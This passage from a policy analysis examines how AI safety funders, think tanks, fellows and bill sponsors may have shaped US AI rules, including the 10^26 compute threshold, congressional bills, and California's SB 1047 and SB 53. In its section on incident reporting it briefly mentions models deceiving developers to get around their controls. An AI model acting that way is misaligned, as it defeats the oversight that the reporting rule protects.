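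Licensing is harder to fit into the theory that RAND was working for Anthropic, on whose trust Matheny sat. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", as Politico noted in the same article, while OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it. RAND was therefore closer to OpenAI than to Anthropic on this question. The order, which required reports but not licences, was closer to Clark's position. This is not evidence that Clark caused the outcome, since many companies and officials disliked licensing.

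### Who proposed a compute threshold

The idea of using training compute to decide which models the government should know about is older than RAND's involvement. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) submitted *Future of compute review* as evidence to a British government review of the country's computing needs. They proposed a "tiered" system in which the government would monitor AI development according to how much compute it used. They argued that compute is easier to monitor than data, algorithms or talent because it is easy to quantify and a few suppliers and users account for most of it.

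The review did not take up the suggestion. In their 2023 response, Whittlestone, Avin and three others made it more concrete, proposing that companies report training runs above a "very high" threshold and perhaps later apply for a licence. They did not give a number for the threshold, but they cited a blog post in which Altman had already written that major governments should "have insight about training runs above a certain scale".

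Biden's order adopted the reporting duty in full and the customer checks in part. The response's two other proposals concerned a planned British research computer. Without them, it scores 1.5 out of 2, or 75%, on the scoring used above, compared with 42% for Alstott. Its proposals were more limited than Alstott's, which helped its score. But it was a four-page reply to a different government, and its high score is a good reason to distrust the method when several groups want similar things.

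Some of the people who wrote these documents worked at safety-funded organisations and others at AI companies. Five people prepared the 2022 evidence. One worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and two were at the University of Cambridge, one of them at its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded. The other two, Jack Clark and Jared Mueller, worked for Anthropic. The 2023 response added two researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Open Philanthropy funded, and one from OpenAI. The two groups are not fully separate, because Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, which Moskovitz joined. These ties do not establish who paid for the work on either document.

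Four of the five people who signed the 2023 response later co-wrote Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), a long paper on governing AI through computing power, published less than four months after Biden signed the order. A fairly small group proposed the idea and then supplied much of the scholarship explaining it. Officials seeking expert opinion on compute thresholds would have found the same names repeatedly, whoever first drew their attention to the subject.

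*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in the month of the order, argued for a "dynamic" threshold rather than a fixed number, because better algorithms let developers get the same results from less compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes a threshold as a way to detect models that deserve a closer look, after which regulators should rely on evaluations and risk assessments. Biden nominally followed the idea that the threshold should change, since he meant his own figures to be temporary, but the interim number was the one that spread.

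### How 10^26 travelled

The most striking match between Alstott's testimony and the order is the figure of 10^26 operations, but it is weak evidence that RAND supplied the figure, because officials could have reached it themselves. Alstott described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before". Two months earlier, the companies' commitments had covered models more powerful than those then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Anyone turning that scope into a number would have looked just above the largest existing model and rounded to a power of ten, which gives 10^26. As an invented example, suppose the order would contain this figure with probability 0.9 if RAND supplied it and 0.5 if officials worked it out themselves. The likelihood ratio would be 1.8, which would hardly change the mind of anyone who already had a view.

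SB 1047 and SB 53 share wording with the executive order that independent arithmetic can't explain. SB 1047 used the order's wording for the threshold, as the alignment score shows, and added that the training must have cost over $100 million. It also borrowed the order's definition of a computing cluster, with the same figures and the odd phrase "transitively connected", which two drafters would not have chosen separately. SB 53 kept the figure of 10^26 and the wording around it, and it counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning as well as for the original run.

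| Text | Threshold | What else narrows or widens it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| SB 1047, passed August 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million; separate test for fine-tuned versions |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million; separate test for models distilled from a frontier model |
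| SB 53, signed September 2025 | 10^26 | Heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Regulators presume that a model above the line poses systemic risk |

The European threshold has a separate origin. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training and counts only floating-point operations, while the American texts also count integer operations. Its threshold is also a tenth of the American one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a developer that keeps pace with the frontier would come under the European rule well over a year before the American ones.

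The same growth rate helps to show whether legislators copied the threshold or calculated it afresh. In the two years between Alstott's testimony and the signing of SB 53, frontier training compute would have doubled four times, a sixteenfold increase. A threshold that began several times above the largest model would by then have been below it. Legislators in 2025 who wanted a line just above the frontier would have needed something nearer to 10^27. California's legislators kept the old figure, which suggests that they copied it. They may also have had a new reason to keep it, because a bill that requires existing frontier developers to publish safety frameworks has to cover the models they already sell. The wording around the number is better evidence of its origin than the number itself, and the same is true of newer bills such as Utah's HB 286 and the federal FRONTIER Act.

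### Persuasion or convenience

Copying can mean that the original drafters persuaded the people who copied them, or that the copyists were in a hurry. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied state bills based on models from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that brings legislators and companies together, and found that legislators with little experience, time or staff were the most likely to use them. That explanation generally fits California less well because its legislature is one of the best staffed in the country, though hardly any legislature employed specialists in training compute in 2024.

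There were good practical reasons to reuse the number. Companies already knew the unit and had already had to work out whether they were above the line. A sponsor whose bill was called extreme could answer that the federal government had drawn the line in the same place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that 10^26 "has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny", and once a figure is standard, people adopt it without re-examining the case for it. The number could therefore have spread without anyone at RAND or GovAI speaking to a legislator.

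Even if states adopted the 10^26 threshold for convenience, its existence may still have made a difference. EU negotiators had settled on 10^25 by December 2023, two months before Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Without Biden's figure, California's drafters might well have borrowed Europe's, and their bill would then have relied almost entirely on its $100 million cost test to exempt smaller developers. So whoever chose 10^26 in 2023 probably affected which companies American states regulate, but had little to do with whether those states legislated at all. If that person worked at RAND, any account of RAND's influence should include this effect, which was to make the rules narrower.

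## Congress: placed fellows, failed bills and enacted provisions

Congress publishes its bills and votes, so outsiders can follow a federal bill much more closely than the drafting of an executive order. But they cannot see who wrote the bill, because staff do most of the drafting and only members' names go on it. Researchers have therefore tried to infer what staff contribute from what happens when people change jobs.

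### How much staff change legislation

Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which cover about 15,000 people in members' personal offices. Some 2,800 of them moved from one office to another. If an office introduces more bills after someone arrives, and her old office introduces fewer, part of the change is probably her doing. The model treats an office's output in each quarter as a sum:

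bills = effects of its staff + effect of the office and its member + effect of the quarter

When enough staff move between offices, their effect can be separated from that of the members they work for. Staff account for 49% of the gap in bills introduced between offices above and below the median. Their share falls to 20–25% for bills that leave committee or pass the House, probably because committee staff and party leaders take over at those stages. It is about 40% for bills that become law.

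Personal staff therefore seem to matter most in drafting bills, where a placed fellow is also likely to help. Kao and Ji found that staff within an office are highly substitutable, so an office that lost one drafter could produce nearly as many bills with another, though the replacement might write different ones. On issues that cut across the usual left-right divide, staff account for about 80% of the ideological differences between offices. If AI safety is one of those issues, a fellow could affect the content of bills more than their number.

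The estimates also credit staffers with some work by outsiders. If a lobbyist keeps giving draft bills to the same staffer as the staffer moves between offices, the model credits the staffer with all of them. The same would happen with a think tank's drafts.

Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, examined whether staff carry methods and opinions from one member to the next. They linked two members if a senior or policy aide had worked for both within about six years, and tested whether linked members were more alike than their party, district and seniority would predict. Linked members were slightly more alike. When the average legislative effectiveness score of a member's linked colleagues was one point higher, the member's own score was 0.043 points higher. Scores average about 1, and most differences between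 members are far larger than 0.043. The equivalent figure for voting records was 0.028.

Members who share aides may resemble each other because like-minded members hire the same sort of people. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at pairs of members who would share a senior aide only in a later Congress. If the aide caused the resemblance, these pairs should not yet have shown it. The estimate for them was 0.027, but the true value could easily be zero and could also be as large as the main result, so they warn against reading their findings as entirely causal. Landgrave (2026), in *Do State Legislative Staffer Networks Influence Roll-call Voting?*, ran a similar test on shared aides in Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico and found no consistent effect on votes.

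Lobbying fees provide cleaner evidence that connections are worth money. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) studied lobbyists who had once worked in Congress. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator saw their revenue fall by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist, compared with similar lobbyists whose senators stayed. The drop came within six months and lasted. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator. The Senate estimate depends on 88 lobbyists, and the effect of losing a House member was too small to distinguish from zero. The study measures what clients paid, which may have been for access that never changed a bill.

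In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes invited the chiefs of staff and legislative directors of every congressional office to take a survey, reported in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018). Only 101 people, or 9.6%, took part. In a list experiment, some respondents saw a list of harmless statements and others saw the same list with a sensitive one added. Respondents said only how many statements were true of them, so the difference between the group averages shows how common the sensitive behaviour is without exposing anyone. About 45% had changed their opinion of legislation after a group gave money to their boss's campaign. This figure is rough because there were so few respondents, and the study did not examine effects on policy. But if campaign donors can change senior aides' minds, a well-informed colleague in the same office probably can too.

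### Fellows whom outsiders pay

None of these studies isolates fellows on outside salaries. The payroll records Kao and Ji used leave out people the House does not pay, so their model would attribute a Horizon fellow's work to the member or the fellow's colleagues. Montgomery and Nyhan identified influential staff by job title, and their list of titles did not include "fellow".

The House and Senate let fellows do the same work as permanent staff. The Project On Government Oversight's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* describes them writing legislation and speeches and representing members in meetings, under the same ethics rules as everyone else in the office. Occasionally a provision can be traced to a fellow. According to Physics Today's *Science fellows craft policy on Capitol Hill* (2007), Kevin Whittlesey, a fellow sponsored by two scientific societies,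 contributed guidelines on communication between scientists and the public to the America COMPETES Act, a 2007 law on research and education. A placed fellow can therefore get text into a statute, though this clause was minor and few people had reason to oppose it.

The nearest thing to an evaluation of such a programme covers TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. David Shorr interviewed ten current and former fellows and seven managers, with funding from the Ford Foundation, according to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*. People who ran or took part in a programme can explain what the fellows did, but they have good reason to think well of it. In *Our impact*, TechCongress credits its fellows with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a 2021 law restricting imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. That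 bill met almost no opposition in its final vote, so a fellow is more likely to have affected its wording or timing than its passage.

*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a randomised trial that matched outside researchers with congressional offices, and reports that the matching increased the use of research in legislation. The pilot involved ten offices and questions about children and young people. If more offices wanted fellows than Horizon could supply, it could run a similar trial by assigning fellows by lot and comparing the later bills of offices that did and didn't receive one. Without a trial, any comparison has to account for offices that ask for an AI fellow because they already plan to work on AI.

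This problem is severe for the offices that Politico named in 2023. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were already leading work on AI for Schumer, so they would have introduced AI bills even without Horizon. The table lists some of the main bills and proposals from these offices and from the office of Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who also hosted a Horizon fellow.

| Proposal | Office that hosted a fellow | What it would have done | Outcome |
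|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act, July 2023 | Heinrich, Rounds, Young | Give academic researchers access to computing power and data | Not enacted |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, September 2023 | Blumenthal | License developers of advanced models | Not enacted |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, April 2024 | Young; Senate Commerce Committee | Put the US AI Safety Institute into statute | Not enacted |
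| Consumers LEARN AI Act, July 2024 | Rounds | Run a national campaign to teach consumers about AI | Not enacted |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Banks | Give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips | In the Senate's defence bill, but not in the final act |

Only some of these proposals resemble what AI safety philanthropies want. The Consumers LEARN AI Act, which Rounds introduced with Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would have taught people about uses such as personal finance, health advice and creative work (Wagstaff, 2026). A funder worried about human extinction is unlikely to have made that a priority. Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, the Commerce Committee fellow's main subject, in August 2022, before the first Horizon fellows started, so the fellow could have influenced how agencies carried it out but not what it said.

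### Licensing in the Senate

The most ambitious proposal came from Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Their September 2023 framework called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or use AI for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. It also called for protecting children and making AI companies liable for harm.

Several people with AI safety funding wanted licensing. Alstott's proposal had reached congressional staff months before the framework appeared. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* noted that the supporters besides Matheny included Paul Scharre, whose work at another Washington think tank had been funded by Open Philanthropy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its Horizon fellow was helping with the plan.

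OpenAI is the best-documented alternative source of the licensing idea. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license AI developers in May 2023, at a hearing of the Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Hawley was the senior Republican. TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to organise that hearing. The two senators would have heard the idea from Altman even if nobody at RAND or Horizon had spoken to them. Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI, so the fellow's presence is evidence for influence by either OpenAI or the philanthropy-funded programmes. The clauses on liability and children fit the senators' long-running quarrels with social media companies better than the interests of a catastrophic-risk funder.

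In September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of the most advanced models submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before release. Horizon fellowships last at most two years, so the fellow Politico wrote about would have been at or near the end of the placement by then, unless Blumenthal had hired the fellow. That suggests the senators' continued interest did not depend on one person. Congress has not enacted this bill either.

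### What Congress did enact

Legisletter's *AI Regulation*, an overview of pending bills, counts one AI bill that had become law by early 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it. A bill that would let victims of such images sue passed the Senate in January 2026 but had gone no further by August, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

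That count leaves out clauses inside larger laws, especially the annual defence authorisation act. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach proposals that could not pass alone. One was the GAIN AI Act, which Banks introduced in August 2025 and senators added to their version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether its Horizon fellow had worked on it. While the fellow worked there, the office drafted letters with Elizabeth Warren's staff about Nvidia's dealings with China. The fellow therefore had access, and the letters were on a related subject, but China hawks had wanted tighter chip controls for years.

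Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence act in December 2025. Lau and colleagues recount that in the same month, after long lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A fellow may have helped to write the bill, but Nvidia, a much richer interest, defeated it.

The final act contains a clause that people worried about advanced AI might have written. It orders the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but puts no duty on AI companies. The committee will study where the technology is heading, including the possibility of systems with human-level abilities across most tasks, and propose policies for adopting such systems and limiting their risks.

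It is unclear who proposed the clause. The Washington Examiner looked for legislation that Horizon fellows might have influenced and picked out Banks's chip bill, not this committee. The armed services committees and the Pentagon had their own reasons to want a forecast, since they worry about China getting there first. A record of the clause's first draft, or a claim of credit from the member who offered it, would help decide between these explanations. Without either, the only evidence for safety-funded influence is the clause's subject, which is weak evidence.

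Members of Congress are again considering chip clauses for the fiscal 2027 act, which was still pending at the start of December 2026. They have circulated text from four bills, one of which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and Chinese access to them through the cloud. The House leaders of both parties have supported adding some restrictions. Fellows and think tanks played no part in the immediate cause, a November scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

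Fellows whose bills failed may still have helped prepare the text for later use. *Congressional Fellowship Program*, an essay written during the Congress of 2013–14, argues that fellows who work on bills that "will go nowhere" are not wasting their time, because each attempt lets experts and interest groups test a proposal before there is a chance to pass it. If so, a count of enacted clauses understates what fellows do. But a funder could easily abuse this argument by claiming credit for any later law that resembles a failed bill its fellows worked on. Supporting such a claim would require a draft to which the fellow contributed and a later text that kept the contribution.

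### The moratorium vote of July 2025

People can also influence policy by blocking a provision. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Cruz led the effort to keep a version of the ban in the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

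The size of the majority is a poor measure of how close the fight was, since even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium in the end. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Any account of who caused the result therefore has to explain those four votes.

The record is clearest for Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. She first agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws protecting children and performers. Child-safety advocates objected that the exemptions were too weak, because the exempted laws still could not put an "undue" burden on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day and proposed the amendment that removed the ban. Her stated reasons, which did not include catastrophic risk, were that the clause could let technology companies continue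 exploiting children, creators and conservatives, and that Congress should pass its own protections first.

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate leaders to drop the ban, which gave senators in their party another reason to vote no. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already opposed it, and Hawley and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had criticised it too. Because the ban limited their own states' powers, senators had reason to oppose it without any advice from think tanks.

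Groups concerned with catastrophic risk also campaigned against the ban, including Encode, which has received money from two safety funders, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson. They were active before the vote, so they could have affected it. But without them, the child-safety groups and governors would still have opposed the ban, Blackburn's stated reasons would still have applied, and the ban would very probably have failed. The strongest case for their influence is that they helped draw attention to the clause early, when few people had noticed it in a very long budget bill. To test this, one would need to know who first alerted the governors and the child-safety groups.

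Whoever deserves the credit, the vote against the ban on state AI laws did more to advance the legislative aims of people funded by AI safety donors than any clause they are known to have placed in a federal statute. California enacted SB 53 less than three months later. Had the ban been in force, that law could have cost the state broadband money. House Republican leaders tried to add a provision preempting state AI laws to the fiscal 2026 defence act but gave up in December 2025. Trump then issued an executive order targeting those laws.

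### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a new preemption proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks and would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements.

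The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 uses the same phrase, figures and revenue threshold. Trahan's office indirectly acknowledged the borrowing, saying that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Any influence safety-funded groups had on the wording of SB 53 would therefore have carried over into the federal draft, even if none of them had spoken to Obernolte or Trahan.

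Safety groups still attacked the draft. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety-focused group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed accepting preemption in exchange. This opposition does not fit well with the critics' picture of a network writing rules for Congress, since these groups would probably have left preemption out if they had drafted the bill.

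Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that praised the bill, but not the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that wants a single national rule.

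On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn Section 9(b) into a floor, meaning that states could keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one. The outline is close to what Carson had asked for in June, when he complained that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, but the timing suggests that the elections prompted the change. Trahan kept preemption in the July bill, seven weeks after the advertisements ran, and changed it only after the elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both chambers. Before the elections she needed Republican votes, and Republicans wanted preemption. Afterwards she needed fewer of those votes, and Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

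Safety groups could still have supplied parts of the new text. Lau and colleagues report that the text would extend incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. People in AI safety have long worried about this practice, but by late 2026 AI companies were openly discussing it too, so the requirement does not show who wrote it.

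Congress has enacted none of this. At the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text of her redraft, and H.R. 9925 had not become law. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

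## California's legislative record: SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature usually names the outside groups behind a bill, so the record for SB 53 is fuller than the record for any federal AI safety provision.

### What it means to sponsor a bill

The sponsor of a California bill usually brings the idea to the author, the legislator who carries the bill, and often supplies a draft. Sponsors also write talking points, lead the testimony at hearings and work for the bill's passage, according to KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*. Capitol Weekly's glossary *Micheli Files* calls a bill author-sponsored when the idea is the legislator's own.

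The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), which prepares bill analyses for the full Senate, names a bill's sponsors on a line headed "Source". For SB 53, it lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

Bills with outside sponsors become law more often than other bills. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), a study of bills from 1993 to 2014, found that 40% of the bills introduced had an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of those that became law. According to KQED's *Bills sponsored in Sacramento by outside groups usually become law*, 67% of sponsored bills passed in the 2013–14 session, compared with 43% of all bills. If 40% of that session's bills had sponsors, about 27% of the others became law.

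Groups prefer bills that can pass and legislators who can pass them, so sponsorship itself may not more than double a bill's chances. The 2022 study still found a link after matching sponsored bills with similar unsponsored ones, though matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. It also found that legislators use fewer group bills as they gain experience. Scott Wiener, who authored both SB 1047 and SB 53, had been a state senator since 2016, so he was less likely than a newcomer to carry a sponsor's draft unchanged.

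Sources disagree about how reliable the sponsor lists are. Rosenhall's Sacramento Bee investigation, *Interest groups often write legislation*, found that no rule required disclosure and that committees listed sponsors inconsistently. California Globe, a news site, says policy committees always list them. The dispute matters little for SB 53, because analysts listed the same three groups at every stage from April to September 2025. The listing is good evidence that these groups had access and almost certainly some input. But it applies to the whole bill, so it does not show which group wanted which clause, or whether Wiener had the idea first.

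### Who pays the sponsors

Economic Security California Action is affiliated with the Economic Security Project, which Chris Hughes helped start in 2016. The project campaigns for cash payments to families and against monopolies. Hughes co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz, but the project began with Hughes's money and did not originate in AI safety.

Encode's donors include two safety funders and several foundations with much broader interests. Without knowing how much each donor gave, nobody can tell whether safety philanthropies supply a substantial part of Encode's budget.

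The Secure AI Project is the closest of the three to the AI safety field because Nick Beckstead used to work at Open Philanthropy. It probably receives AI safety funding, but his past job does not prove that.

SB 1047 had a similar set of sponsors, consisting of Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The best-documented funding tie is indirect, because Open Philanthropy's recorded grants went to the Center for AI Safety, a charity, rather than to the Action Fund, its separate lobbying arm. Safety philanthropy helped to build some of these organisations, as critics say, but one sponsor of both bills had a different origin.

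### From the veto to the new bill

Wiener published an outline bill on frontier AI, SB 294, in September 2023, before Biden's executive order. He followed it in February 2024 with SB 1047, which would have gone much further than SB 53. Developers would have needed safeguards before training a model, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the bill's scope and set auditing standards. Operators of computing clusters would have had to assess whether customers meant to train a model covered by the bill.

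Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, ignored whether people were using them in risky settings, and was not based on enough evidence.

Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. All three institutions are far older than AI safety philanthropy, though individual researchers who worked on the report could still have received grants from it. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, so Newsom is very unlikely to have picked her to please the bill's sponsors.

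The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose their risks and safeguards and report serious incidents, and that the law protect more kinds of whistleblowing. It also favoured independent evaluation and thresholds that officials could update, but it did not endorse any bill.

SB 53 was already under way. The Senate Judiciary Committee's (2025) analysis for a hearing on 8 April described a bill with two parts, protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May, before it contained any duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident. Wiener added those duties in July, three weeks after the report and a week after the US Senate removed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

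An Assembly committee strengthened SB 53 on 16 July, and Wiener accepted a large set of cuts on 5 September. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, April 2025 | SB 53 after committee, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training; no release of models posing unreasonable risk | None | Published in detail | Published, by developers with revenue above $500 million |
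| Independent audit | Yes | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | None | To the Attorney General within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; same 24-hour rule |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Employees | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees who handle safety risks |
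| CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster | Same | Same | Same |
| Highest state penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | None specified | $10 million | $1 million |

### Safety frameworks

Some companies wrote safety plans before Wiener proposed to require them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In its letter supporting SB 53, it said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. The bill's sponsors said they were building on these plans. Encode AI (2025), as the group now calls itself, announced that the bill would codify companies' voluntary commitments "to level the playing field and increase industry-wide accountability".

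Senator Scott Wiener's office used almost the same language as Encode's release in *What They Are Saying*, writing that the bill codified those commitments "to establish a level playing field and ensure greater accountability across the industry". The two evidently shared talking points, as a bill's sponsors and authors normally do. Encode's release came two months earlier, but Wiener's staff could have written the line for both.

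A letter from the Secure AI Project and its allies is better evidence that sponsors worked on the text. It matches the bill's clauses to passages in the working group's report, saying that one passage "forms the basis for 22757.12(c)(3)". In the July text, that subparagraph required developers to explain why they had decided to release a model. Knowing where the subparagraph came from suggests that the sponsors helped draft it, although a careful advocate could have found the match afterwards. The letter also traces parts of the safety plan to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard that the report cites prominently.

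The bill no longer requires developers to explain their release decisions, the clause that the sponsors could tie most precisely to a sentence in the report. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists what a large developer must publish about a new model: summaries of its risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under its framework.

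The July text of SB 53 required companies to publish assessments of the risks from using models internally. Under the final law, they send confidential summaries to the state instead. SB 1047 required a developer to be able to shut a model down. This later became a duty to disclose whether the developer could do so, which was then removed from the list of required contents.

The sponsors' most probable contribution is making voluntary plans binding. A developer that publishes a framework under SB 53 must follow it or risk a fine. Companies had little reason to ask for this except to bind competitors, which was Anthropic's argument for it.

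### Incident reporting

SB 1047 included an incident-reporting requirement before SB 53 did. The working group recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 does this by letting members of the public report too. New York's legislature had also passed a reporting requirement in June 2025, so Wiener had several models for SB 53's reporting rules.

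The 24-hour rule for threats to life came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In its July analysis, the committee (2025) compared the bill's 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour deadline and questioned whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an emergency. The sponsors may have suggested the change, but the committee's comparison is enough to explain it.

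The September cuts narrowed what developers must report. Under the July text, any theft of a frontier model's weights counted as a critical safety incident. Under the law, a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a company's best model without the company having to report it to California immediately. The cuts also removed a requirement, which the committee had wanted, that developers report when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds.

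One surviving provision looks like the work of people who worry about losing control of AI. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Wiener's office called this a world first. Safety-funded researchers have studied such behaviour for years, and the sponsors would have wanted the clause. But Wiener added it three weeks after the working group published a report warning that capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors". A draft of the July amendments that names the proposer would settle where the clause came from.

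### Whistleblowers and the public computing cluster

Whistleblower protection was in SB 1047, and SB 53 included it from the spring of 2025, so it cannot have originated in the final working group report. The sponsors argued in April that workers at AI companies could see dangers that broke no existing law and would be unprotected if they spoke up. They also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal channels for raising concerns.

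Another explanation is a scandal at OpenAI, which faced criticism in May 2024 for pressing departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, credits the controversy with building support for legal protection, including a bipartisan bill in Congress. The California sponsors did not create that support, but they were ready to use it.

In July, SB 53's whistleblower protection covered contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who assess catastrophic risk. By September it covered only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. Outside testers and auditors lost protection, and some of the best-known testers work for nonprofits funded by AI safety donors. The sponsors' allies therefore lost a clause that would have protected them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they controlled the text.

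CalCompute has the clearest link to a particular sponsor. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) puts the cluster ahead of the safety rules and calls it a public alternative to the three companies that dominate cloud computing. This fits the group's long campaign against concentrated corporate power. A funder focused on catastrophic risk would be less likely to make cheaper large-scale computing its top priority.

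The release still overstates the result by saying the law creates the cluster. SB 53 sets up a 14-member consortium to design one, and only if the legislature provides the money. The state's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $2.5 million on the planning. CalCompute survived every round of amendments, perhaps because it cost AI companies nothing and the state very little.

### Audits and penalties

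The July amendments that Wiener announced with the sponsors contained no audits. The Assembly committee added them a week later, citing the working group's recommendation of independent evaluation and New York's bill, which required it. Large developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, a start date meant to give a market for auditors time to grow. Wiener agreed to the committee's amendments, although committee amendments can be hostile, according to the California State Assembly's *Glossary*.

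The committee thus restored the audits, which SB 1047's sponsors had wanted and the 2025 sponsors had apparently not pressed for in public. The audits were removed in September despite the working group's support.

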